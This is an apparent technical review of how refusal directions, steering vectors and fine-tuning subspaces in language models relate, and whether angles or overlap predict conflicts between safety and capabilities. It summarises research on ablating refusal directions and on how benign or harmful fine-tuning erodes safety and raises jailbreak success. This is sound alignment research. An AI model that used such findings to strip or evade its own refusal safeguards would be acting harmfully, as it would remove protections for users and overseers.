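The method is hard to apply to alignment properties because Park and colleagues don't address the middle layers, where developers usually steer models, and because no word pairs differ only in honesty. Whether two properties can be separated can also depend on the request. A model can be both helpful and cautious about a cooking question, but it can't both answer and refuse a request for a weapon.

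### Where in the model an angle means something

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that angles are less reliable in some parts of a model than in others. An attention head weights tokens using dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. Stretching all the queries along one direction and shrinking all the keys along it by the same factor leaves these dot products unchanged, but it can change the angle between two queries. That angle therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. The change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

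The same argument applies to the output of an attention head. We can multiply that output by any invertible matrix without changing the model's behaviour, as long as we multiply the weights applied to it next by the inverse. Ma and colleagues measured the angles between helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty on this output. Another model with identical behaviour could have had very different angles, which is another reason not to infer much from the 64 to 72 degrees they found between helpfulness and harmlessness.

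Yao and colleagues point out that if $A$ transforms the activations, a steering (writing) vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a reading vector $w$ becomes $(A^{-1})^\top w$. Their dot product $w \cdot v$ stays the same, so it is a safer basis for predicting conflicts than the angle between two steering vectors, which $A$ can change.

### Refusal cones

Even with the right inner product, one direction may not be enough to represent a property. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions by optimisation. They started from random vectors and adjusted them until adding one made the model refuse and ablating it stopped refusals, with little effect on harmless requests. They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. A refusal cone contains every vector of the form

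$$r = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_n b_n, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

apart from zero, where the $b_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors and every vector in the cone controls refusal. With two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between $b_1$ and $b_2$. Negative multiples are excluded because they could work against refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they sampled 256 vectors from it and measured the effect of each. More of the sampled vectors worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small Qwen models than in large ones.

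Orthogonal directions can control the same behavior, as $b_1$ and $b_2$ do. If a developer treats $b_1$ as the only refusal direction, a steering vector for another trait could lie along $b_2$ and still change refusals, even though its cosine with $b_1$ is exactly zero. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues' steering vectors kept most of their effect after losing their refusal component.

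Comparing a steering vector with the whole cone would catch some of these cases. For example, a vector with cosines of 0, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2 with the five basis vectors has a component of length 0.4 in the space they span, but comparing it with $b_1$ alone would miss this overlap. Wollschläger and colleagues can't rule out that other, undiscovered regions also control refusal.

### Later layers can connect orthogonal directions

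Suppose a model represents one property in the first coordinate of an activation and another in the second. An activation of (4, 1) enters a layer that adds half of the first coordinate to the second, which gives (4, 3). If someone ablates the first coordinate before the layer by setting it to zero, the layer outputs (0, 1). The second coordinate is then 1 instead of 3, even though the two directions are orthogonal.

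Orthogonal directions can affect each other even in a linear layer like this one, but nonlinearity makes the effect harder to detect. If the layer adds half of the first coordinate only when that coordinate exceeds 3, ablation changes the result for (4, 1) but not for (2, 1), so a test would miss the effect if none of its prompts pushed the first coordinate above 3.

Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual difference-in-means one. Ablating either direction changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. They measured this by running the model on 128 harmful instructions and tracking how closely the last token's activation aligned with each direction in every layer.

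They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and let $x^{(l)}_{-s}$ be the activation when direction $s$ is ablated at every layer. Directions $r$ and $s$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, for every layer in the set,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-s}, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, s) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-r}, s)$$

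In other words, ablating one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other, at any layer.

Real directions satisfy this only approximately. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for such directions by penalising the squared changes in cosine, and in Gemma 2 2B they found one that barely interacts with the difference-in-means direction. They then searched for more, each independent of all the earlier ones, and found several that affected refusal more than random vectors did, although the effects weakened as the search went on.

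The main evidence that the test picks out separate mechanisms is that, in Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together had a larger effect than ablating one, and the effect grew with the number of directions. Ablating difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce this improvement. But those directions are probably similar to one another, so ablating a second one may remove little more. A better comparison would use directions that are orthogonal but fail the test. If ablating more of those increased the effect just as much, representational independence would not explain the result.

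The definition uses a cosine, so ablating one direction can change the result for an orthogonal direction by shortening the activation. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8 with (0, 1). Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 4) and raises the cosine to 1, although the second coordinate hasn't changed. This should rarely matter in practice, because removing a component a tenth as long as the activation shortens the activation by only 0.5%.

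A bigger limitation is that the test measures activations rather than behaviour. The directions that passed it all control refusal, so independent directions can affect the same property. An honesty vector could be representationally independent of one refusal direction and still change refusals through another.

The test takes fairly little compute, though. Applying it to all 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues scored, with 128 prompts, would mean running each prompt once normally and once with each direction ablated. That is about 8,700 runs, none of which requires generating or scoring an answer.

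### Orthogonal directions can have related scores

Developers also use directions to monitor properties, scoring each activation by its dot product with a property's direction. Scores from two orthogonal directions can still be statistically dependent, meaning that knowing one gives information about the other. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) proves that in three or more dimensions, neither orthogonality nor independence implies the other.

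Their counterexample is a vector spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere. The vector's first and second coordinates are its scores along two orthogonal directions, and they are uncorrelated. But on a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, the squares of the three coordinates must add up to 1. The second coordinate can therefore be anything from −1 to 1 when the first is 0, but only between −0.44 and 0.44 when the first is 0.9.

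On a sphere, this dependence almost disappears in high dimensions. The correlation between the squares of two coordinates is $-1/(d-1)$, which is −0.5 in three dimensions and about −0.0002 in 4,096. Unequal variance is a more serious problem for real activations. Suppose two coordinates vary independently with variances of 4 and 1. Scores along the orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) then have a correlation of 0.6. Scores along (1, 2) and (1, −2) are uncorrelated, even though the directions have a cosine of −0.6.

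This could cause side effects when developers choose training data. If they kept only examples that score high along (1, 1), those examples would also tend to score high along (1, −1), and training on them might change both properties.

Two properties can have correlated scores even when steering one doesn't change the other. Adding (1, 1) to every activation leaves every score along (1, −1) unchanged at that layer, despite the correlation of 0.6. This is possible because steering changes one property while the input stays the same, and the correlation only describes which properties occur together across different inputs.

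### Different vectors with the same effect

A property may not have a definite set of directions, because steering vectors can contain inert components, which change their angles without changing their effects. Even two orthogonal vectors could therefore have exactly the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that a model's outputs can't determine which steering vector is the right one for a trait, and call this non-identifiability.

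How often this matters depends on how much of the activation space is inert. Venkatesh and Kurapath tried to show that most of it is. They added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for five traits, and the trait scores of the generated text changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B.

But the random vectors did change the models' outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how much the scores for every possible next token changed. In Qwen, adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector changed them 85% to 105% as much as steering did. In Llama, the range was 54% to 84%.

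They point out that adding a random vector $u$ to the steering vector $v$ had less effect than replacing $v$ with a random vector. That would happen even if no direction were inert. Adding $u$ changes the intervention by a vector as long as $v$, while replacing $v$ with an orthogonal vector of the same length changes it by $\sqrt{2}$ times that length. If all directions matter equally, the expected ratio of the first effect to the second is therefore about 0.71, and the measured ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

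Their estimate of the number of inert dimensions has a similar problem. It counts the dimensions along which activations hardly varied across 200 prompts, but 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions. Over 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would therefore look inert no matter what the model used them for.

The extent of non-identifiability in real models is therefore unclear. If a random vector changes the output about as much as steering does but doesn't change the trait score, it has changed something else about the answers. There may be a risk that this is another alignment property that nobody scored.

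Steering vectors can also be almost parallel and still have different effects. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that a model's behaviour is far more sensitive to changes in a steering vector along some directions than along others. They removed the small part of each steering vector that lay along the most sensitive directions. The edited vectors typically had a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the originals, but had different effects when the models wrote longer answers.

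When two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.974, only about 5% of each vector's squared length lies outside the direction of the other. If that small part is enough to change behaviour, two vectors with a cosine near zero could also interact through a small component they share. Cosine similarity weights every direction in the activation space equally, but some directions affect the model's behaviour more than others.

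### Two kinds of refusal at 75 degrees

Angles can still be useful, since directions far apart sometimes do have separate functions. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) give an example in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. They studied two kinds of request that Gemma-2-9B refuses: harmful requests, and questions about itself, such as what its system prompt is. For each kind, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the model's activations on those requests from its activations on ordinary questions, at layer 20 of 42. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine of 0.252, or an angle of about 75 degrees.

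That cosine is far above what chance would produce in 3,584 dimensions, but it doesn't have to mean the two kinds of refusal are related. Both directions are differences from the average activation on the same ordinary questions. If three group averages are all equally far apart, the differences from one of them to the other two form an angle of 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5, even when those two groups have nothing special in common.

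Khindkar and Povarova tested the effect of switching off features instead of relying on the angle. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Switching off the 250 features most associated with one kind of refusal substantially reduced refusals of that kind, while refusals of the other kind stayed at 95% to 100%. Switching off random features had no such effect.

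This is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal are largely separate at layer 20, although the samples were small. If the model still refuses all of 20 prompts, its true refusal rate could be as low as about 86%. The separation also didn't hold at layer 31, where switching off the features for harmful requests weakened refusals of questions about the model almost as much as it weakened refusals of harmful requests.

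In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added a difference-in-means direction for harmful requests while asking the model about itself. The model still mostly refused, but it began to explain its refusals in terms of harm and illegality. Such terms rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random vectors of the same size. Whether the two directions are independent therefore depends on what one measures. At layer 20, changing one had little effect on whether the model refused the other kind of request, but a large effect on the reasons it gave for refusing.

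Adding the direction for self-related questions to harmful requests had a smaller effect, raising phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe the difference as roughly tenfold, but the increases were 7.8 and 2.5, which is closer to threefold. The two word lists also aren't directly comparable. If the asymmetry is real, the angle between the two directions could not have predicted it, because that angle is the same whichever direction is added.

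The study also doesn't show that the 75-degree angle caused the separation, because the interventions used autoencoder features and difference-in-means vectors, not the classifier directions that form the angle. Similar geometry can also accompany a different result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also studied Gemma-2-9B and found distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal, but steering along any of them made the model refuse about equally well.

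These two results are compatible because adding a direction tests whether it is enough to cause refusal, while removing it tests whether the model relies on it. Several directions may each be enough to cause refusal, even if the model relies on only some of them for a given kind of request. A forecast therefore has to be based on the intervention developers plan to use, since an ablation experiment might miss side effects that appear when they add a vector.

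### Screening by angle

A large cosine between two properties' directions is still a good reason to test the pair early, especially if the cosine exceeds what a shared baseline would produce and has the same sign across extraction methods and nearby layers.

Developers can leave pairs with a cosine near zero until later, but they still have reason to test them. They can estimate how many conflicts a cosine screen misses by running steering tests on a random sample of the pairs it cleared. The 67 behaviours in Ong and colleagues' data form 2,211 pairs. Suppose the screen clears 2,000 of them, and developers test 60 of those and find no conflicts. With 95% confidence, the share of conflicts among the cleared pairs is below about 5%, which could still mean close to 100 missed conflicts. The real uncertainty is larger because some pairs share a behaviour.

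Developers could use representational independence as a second screen, since it detects coupling in later layers that the angle between two directions misses. To establish which property harms the other, by how much, and on which requests, they have to change the model and score its answers. The result applies only to the kind of change they tested, because a steering experiment adds one vector at a chosen layer, whereas fine-tuning can change many directions in every layer at once.

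## Overlap between the subspaces of fine-tuning updates

Fine-tuning changes a model's weight matrices along many directions, so researchers often compare two updates by measuring how much the subspaces spanned by their main directions overlap.

### Principal angles, overlap and energy share

Two lines form a single angle, but larger subspaces form several, called principal angles, one for each dimension of the smaller subspace. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces (unit vectors at right angles to each other), the singular values of $Q_1^\top Q_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles.

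Ponkshe and colleagues combine these angles into one score, mode subspace overlap. For subspaces with $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_1^\top Q_2$, which equals the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles. The overlap is therefore the average squared cosine of these angles. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when the larger subspace contains the smaller one.

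Random subspaces also overlap. For two random subspaces, each entry of $Q_1^\top Q_2$ is the dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, so its square averages $1/d$. The squares of all $k_1 k_2$ entries therefore sum to $k_1 k_2/d$ on average. Dividing this sum by the dimension of the smaller subspace gives a chance level of $\max(k_1, k_2)/d$.

For example, the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) share their first direction, so the first principal angle is 0 degrees. The second angle has a cosine of 0.6, so it is about 53 degrees. The overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, barely above the chance level of 0.67 for two planes in three dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions the chance level would be about 0.0005, so the same two angles would be strong evidence of shared structure.

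The chance level also differs between pairs of updates, so each pair's overlap has to be compared with its own chance level. Ponkshe and colleagues keep the fewest directions that hold a chosen share of an update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). A concentrated update might need 50 directions and a diffuse one 1,000. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is 0.01 for two such concentrated updates and 0.24 for one of each.

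Energy share compares a whole update with a subspace. If $Q$ is an orthonormal basis for the subspace and $P = QQ^\top$ projects onto it, the energy share of an update $\Delta W$ is

$$E = \frac{\|P\,\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}$$

The share of an update's energy that lies in a subspace can be close to chance even when the main directions overlap. A random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions holds a quarter of the energy on average. Suppose an update's top few directions hold 5% of its energy and lie entirely inside a subspace of that size, while the rest of the update is spread at random. The energy share is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.29, barely above chance, although the overlap for those top directions is 1.

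### Searching for a safety subspace

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety training changes a model along directions specific to safety, which developers could then protect. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption in two Llama models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion).

They used two kinds of safety update. The first, the alignment update, is the difference between a developer's released chat model and its base model. They produced the second by fine-tuning base models on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled as safe or unsafe. They then fine-tuned the safer models on 20,000 mathematics problems, 4,000 harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful data.

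In the first experiment, they projected the mathematics or harmful update onto the top directions of the safety update. As controls, they projected it onto a random selection of the safety update's singular vectors and onto singular vectors of a random matrix. In every case the share of the update's energy that remained grew in proportion to the size of the subspace, so neither update was concentrated in the safety update's top directions.

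The top directions had a larger effect on behaviour than random ones. For the released chat models, the table shows how much of each update's full effect remained when the projection kept a quarter of the directions. The effects are the gain in accuracy on school mathematics and the rise in harmfulness, rated on a scale of 1 to 5. The random columns average the two controls.

| Model | Mathematics gain, top directions (%) | Mathematics gain, random (%) | Harmfulness rise, top directions (%) | Harmfulness rise, random (%) |
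|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 35 | 15 | 39 | 22 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen 3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 8 |
| Llama 7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen 7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 15 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful training alike. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion, since the top directions preserved about twice as much of both the mathematics gain and the harmfulness as random directions did. In the three larger models, the top directions preserved far more of the harmfulness than random ones but little or no more of the mathematics gain, which suggests that they may be partly specific to safety. However, the full mathematics gain in those models was only 7 to 11 points, and the accuracies are rounded to whole points, so a one-point change would shift the share of the gain preserved by 9 to 14 percentage points.

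The second experiment showed no such specificity. Ponkshe and colleagues took updates from the mixture of mathematics and harmful data and removed the part within the safety update's top directions. This reduced mathematics accuracy more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed steady and the models rarely refused harmless prompts, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the result. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen 1.5B did not separate safety from mathematics either.

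### Which updates overlap most

If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful training should both use it, since one strengthens refusals and the other weakens them. To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the mathematics, harmful and safety updates in pairs. All three pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the harmful and safety updates were not the pair with the most overlap in any layer of any model they tested.

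In the released chat models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most, and much more than the harmful and safety updates did. They reached the same conclusions with a Llama model safety-trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

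Some of this result could come from how the updates were made. In the released models, the mathematics and harmful updates share a starting point and a training recipe, while the alignment update came from a different training process. This difference can't explain the result for the safety-tuned models, where all three updates used the same recipe. But their harmful update came from only about 125 training steps, compared with about 625 for the mathematics update, so its main directions may contain more noise. Training on both datasets for the same number of steps would test whether the difference in steps matters.

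Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned by activations on mathematics prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful subspaces did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics subspace. This is compatible with the evidence for a refusal direction, because two sets of activations can span the same subspace and still have different averages. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a direction can control refusal in a given model, but they reject the stronger claim that a stable subspace contains only safety.

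### Missing signs and a shared learning subspace

Negating an update doesn't change its overlap with any other update, because a direction and its negative span the same line. Ponkshe and colleagues negated the alignment update before comparing it with the harmful one, so that both would push the model towards harm, but this could not affect the overlap score. The two updates' opposite effects on behaviour therefore can't explain why they overlapped less than other pairs.

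Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the overlap among all the updates as a general learning subspace, a set of directions that training uses whatever the task. If all updates use the same directions, every pair overlaps more than expected by chance, including pairs that help each other and pairs that have no effect on each other. A forecaster who treated any overlap above chance as a sign of conflict would therefore flag every pair.

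Comparing each pair's overlap with the overlap typical of unrelated updates would be better, but the ranking could still be wrong. In the safety-tuned models, ranking by overlap would place training on mathematics above training on harmful answers as a threat to safety.

### Two measures on the same vision models

The choice of measure can determine whether updates seem almost independent or strongly related. In *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned an image model on eight classification tasks, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and satellite images. Xia aimed to merge the eight resulting models into one by combining their updates.

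Xia compared the updates in two ways. The first was to flatten each update to a weight matrix into a vector and take the cosine between two such vectors, which averaged 0.083 over the 28 pairs of tasks. The second was to measure the overlap between the top 16 input directions of each update, which averaged 0.179 against a chance level of 0.018. Xia describes the updates as nearly orthogonal based on the cosine, but no pair is close to orthogonal when measured by the overlap.

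The two measures disagree less than these descriptions suggest. Overlap averages squared cosines, so an overlap of 0.179 corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.42. The cosine of 0.083 is small but well above chance, because the cosine between two random updates to a 768 × 768 matrix would have a standard deviation of only about 0.0013.

The cosine is lower partly because it requires two updates to match in both what they read and what they write. For rank-1 updates $u_1 v_1^\top$ and $u_2 v_2^\top$ made from unit vectors, it is

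$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = (u_1 \cdot u_2)(v_1 \cdot v_2)$$

If both dot products are 0.4, the cosine is 0.16. If the updates have the same input direction but orthogonal output directions, the cosine is 0. Xia's overlap compares input directions, while Ponkshe and colleagues' formula compares output directions, so the two scores can differ for the same pair of updates.

Across the 28 pairs, Xia's two measures have a correlation of 0.84, but they rank some pairs differently. For example, the pair of handwritten digits and traffic signs has a slightly higher cosine than the pair of aerial image tasks (0.109 compared with 0.104) but a lower overlap (0.241 compared with 0.272).

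Overlap also did not predict which tasks merging would damage. The updates for handwritten digits and house numbers overlapped most, at 0.338, but these two tasks had the highest accuracy, 97% and 83%, when Xia added the eight updates together at reduced strength. Textures had the lowest accuracy, 53%, although their update overlapped less than average with the others. Some tasks are harder than others, so a fairer measure of damage would be the accuracy lost relative to the model fine-tuned only on that task.

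Xia then removed from each update the part that acted on the other tasks' top input directions, which raised average accuracy from 75.2% to 89.5%. Removing 16 shared directions from every update instead raised it to 86.5%, so most of the improvement did not require knowing which pairs of tasks overlapped. We would expect this if most of the interference happened in a general learning subspace.

The same method failed on RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on eight language tasks. The average overlap was similar, at 0.142 against a chance level of 0.016, but the merged model scored 31.4, compared with 59.7 for adding the updates at reduced strength. Adding them at full strength scored 39.8, so scaling explains part of the difference, but removing the overlapping parts still made the result worse. Two models can have similar overlap scores even if the shared directions carry interference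 in one and something that every task needs in the other.

### Training one objective in directions orthogonal to another

The strongest evidence that shared directions cause conflict comes from methods that avoid those directions during training. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to make models safer while protecting their general capabilities. They first recorded the activations that reach each weight matrix on 1,000 prompts about common sense, mathematics and code. If $K$ contains these activations as columns, an update with

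$$\Delta W\,K = 0$$

leaves the matrix's outputs on them unchanged. Real activations have at least a small component in almost every direction, so Niu and colleagues find the directions where these components are very small and project each safety gradient onto those. The protection is therefore approximate and covers only inputs similar to the recorded ones.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. BFPO trains on a mixture of safety and general data, and W-DOOR is another safety training method. Neither uses the projection.

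| Training | Attack success rate, SORRY-Bench (%) | Attack success rate, HarmBench (%) | School mathematics (%) | Harder mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 13.8 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| Null-space projection | 19.5 | 0.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 |
| BFPO | 34.3 | 11.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| W-DOOR | 15.0 | 0.5 | 57.9 | 37.2 |

The projection made the model much safer without reducing its accuracy in mathematics. BFPO preserved mathematics just as well but improved safety less, while W-DOOR improved safety at least as much as the projection but greatly reduced accuracy in mathematics. In Llama-3-8B, the projection reduced the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 34.2% to 16.8% and left accuracy in school mathematics about the same. DPO on safety labels reduced the attack success rate to 14.8% but lowered accuracy in school mathematics from 75.4% to 62.6%.

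Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect far fewer directions. They compute the gradients of the model's losses on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, and turn them into two orthonormal directions $u_1$ and $u_2$. From each safety gradient $g$, they remove the components along both:

$$\tilde{g} = g - (g \cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g \cdot u_2)\,u_2$$

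A small step along $-\tilde{g}$ then leaves both losses unchanged to first order. The method removes these components even when they would have improved helpfulness or truthfulness, so it holds both fixed instead of only preventing either from getting worse.

Sun and colleagues average the relative changes on ten benchmarks to summarise performance. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on safe answers and then applied DPO, the projection raised the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 86% of that improvement came from SimpleQA, a factual benchmark on which accuracy rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B the average gain rose from 19.7% to 33.0%, but without SimpleQA it would have fallen from 31.4% to 28.6%. The individual benchmarks are more informative. In Qwen, ordinary safety training lowered instruction following from 64.3% to 51.9%, while training with the projection left it at 64.0%.

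In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) first train a model for harmlessness and use an SVD to find the main directions of that update. They then restrict the next objective's update to directions orthogonal to those. They choose how many directions the new update may use by estimating how far it could lower the reward on safety prompts.

Llama 3 trained for harmlessness and helpfulness with DPO scored 71.2% on harmlessness and had a helpfulness win rate of 60.2%. Adding the projection raised these to 93.8% and 65.7%. With truthfulness as a third objective, the benefits were less even. On one of the two training datasets, harmlessness rose from 51.9% to 91.3%, but the helpfulness win rate fell from 72.9% to 68.8%. In Mistral, harmlessness rose from 39.2% to 88.1% and the helpfulness win rate fell from 73.2% to 67.1%.

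In the two-objective experiment, restricting the helpfulness update made the model more helpful, so ordinary DPO must have fallen short of its frontier. The projection may have prevented some of the conflict while also improving training in general.

### Orthogonality or restraint

These methods might do less damage just because any constraint limits how much the model changes. The experiments by Sun and colleagues are the best test of this because they include other ways of limiting an update, such as averaging the trained model's weights with the original ones, which makes the update smaller, and LoRA, which restricts its rank. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on safe answers followed by DPO. Higher scores are better in every column.

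| Training | Safety, StrongReject | Safety, WildChat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 |
| Weight averaging | 73.4 | 50.0 | 60.4 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 69.9 | 29.4 |
| Orthogonal projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 |

Weight averaging restored most of the lost instruction following but removed much of the safety gain. LoRA made the model very safe but damaged instruction following more than ordinary training did. Only the projection largely preserved both safety and instruction following, so neither a smaller update nor a lower rank explains its success.

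The effect also depends on which direction is removed. When Sun and colleagues used DPO alone, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. Removing the truthfulness direction from the safety gradients kept it at 3.2%, while removing the helpfulness direction kept it at only 1.9%. Helpfulness scores were higher when the helpfulness direction was removed instead, but only by about one point, which could be noise.

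Projection also failed to preserve accuracy on SimpleQA when Sun and colleagues computed the directions only once, at the start of training. Accuracy was then 1.5%, compared with 3.4% when they recomputed the directions every five steps, presumably because the relevant directions changed along with the weights. The fixed directions are a useful control, since projection removed the same number of dimensions but preserved less accuracy.

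None of the three papers compares its method with projection onto random directions in its main experiments. The omission matters least for Sun and colleagues, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions would contain almost none of the safety gradient, so removing them would be nearly the same as ordinary training.

The possibility that any restraint on training would have the same effect matters more for Niu and colleagues, whose projection removes many directions. They compare the projection with a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. Reinforcement learning without either constraint made models safer but less capable, and adding the penalty preserved capabilities but greatly reduced the safety gain. The projection did well on both safety and capabilities, which is evidence that its benefit doesn't come from restraint in general.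 They also report that the weights moved further with the projection than without it, but they judge this from a t-SNE plot, which doesn't reliably preserve distances.

A random subspace would be a poor control for Lin and colleagues' experiment. They tested subspaces with 12 to 26 dimensions, and a random subspace that small would already be almost orthogonal to the harmlessness update in a space of thousands of dimensions. A more informative control would restrict the helpfulness update to the same number of directions inside the harmlessness update's main subspace. If harmlessness then fell much further, overlap would be the likely cause. Lin and colleagues found that harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3% as the subspace grew from 12 to 26 dimensions, but a larger subspace also gives the helpfulness update more freedom, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

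Together, the experiments make it likely that safety training does part of its damage along particular directions. But they don't show that overlap between finished updates predicts conflict. Niu and colleagues protect directions found in activations, and Sun and colleagues protect directions found in gradients. Only Lin and colleagues use the main directions of a fine-tuning update, and they don't test whether pairs with more overlap conflict more.

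These methods succeeded even though Ponkshe and colleagues found that projection could not separate safety from useful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues projected updates after training, whereas these methods project each step during training, which lets the model learn the new behaviour in another way.

For example, suppose that moving two weights by $x$ and $y$ changes safety by $2x + y$ and a capability by $-x$. The update of length 1 that raises safety most is about (0.89, 0.45), which raises safety by 2.24 and lowers the capability by 0.89. Removing the first component afterwards leaves (0, 0.45), which raises safety by 0.45. If training instead freezes the first weight from the start, it can move the second by 1, which raises safety by 1 without lowering the capability.

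The overlap between two ordinary updates reflects the particular path training took. It may help predict what happens if developers combine those updates, but high overlap doesn't mean the two properties have to conflict, because a different training method may avoid most of the damage.

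## How overlap changes during training

A forecast has to use measurements from the starting model, but fine-tuning can change which directions matter for a property. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifted during instruction tuning in all three models it covers, with the largest shift early in training.

Fine-tuning can also shift the layer and token position where researchers find the refusal direction, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). The original direction may still work at the new layer. In a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical data, building the original direction into the new layer's weights cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%.

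### Fisher information and the sensitive subspace

Young's theory used Fisher information for shifts in activations. It can also be defined for weights, where it measures how much a small step in each direction changes the model's answers. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the Fisher information for safety is

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)^\top\right]$$

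The average runs over safety-related prompts and the model's own answers to them, and the gradients are with respect to the weights.

Suppose the starting model already answers these prompts perfectly. We can then define damage as the average KL divergence between its answers and those of the changed model, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Damage is zero at the start and can't be negative, so the start is a minimum and there is no first-order term. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$,

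$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

The eigenvectors of $F$ are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity along its direction. The sensitive subspace for safety contains all linear combinations of the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at 0. If the eigenvalue is 0 along $a$ and 8 along $b$, the damage is $4b^2$. Moving $b$ by 0.1 does 0.04 damage, while moving $a$ by the same amount does none.

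### Why unrelated training looks harmless

If safety depends on only a few directions, training on something unrelated should rarely disturb it. A random update of length $\eta$ to a model with $n$ weights does an average damage of

$$\mathbb{E}[D] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\text{tr}(F)$$

where $\text{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. If a billion-weight model has 1,000 equally sensitive directions and the rest don't matter, this is a millionth of the damage that an update of the same length would do inside the sensitive subspace.

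Real fine-tuning is much more harmful than this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, none chosen to be harmful. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

Fine-tuning updates aren't random, so they may overlap with the sensitive subspace from the beginning. Under a theory proposed in 2026, training instead starts out orthogonal to that subspace and then curves into it.

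### The alignment instability condition

The theory's central idea, the alignment instability condition, has three parts. The first is that safety is concentrated in a few directions, meaning that the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least some value $\lambda$ and the rest sum to nearly zero.

The second is that fine-tuning looks harmless at first. If $g$ is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $P$ projects onto the sensitive subspace, then $Pg$ is close to zero.

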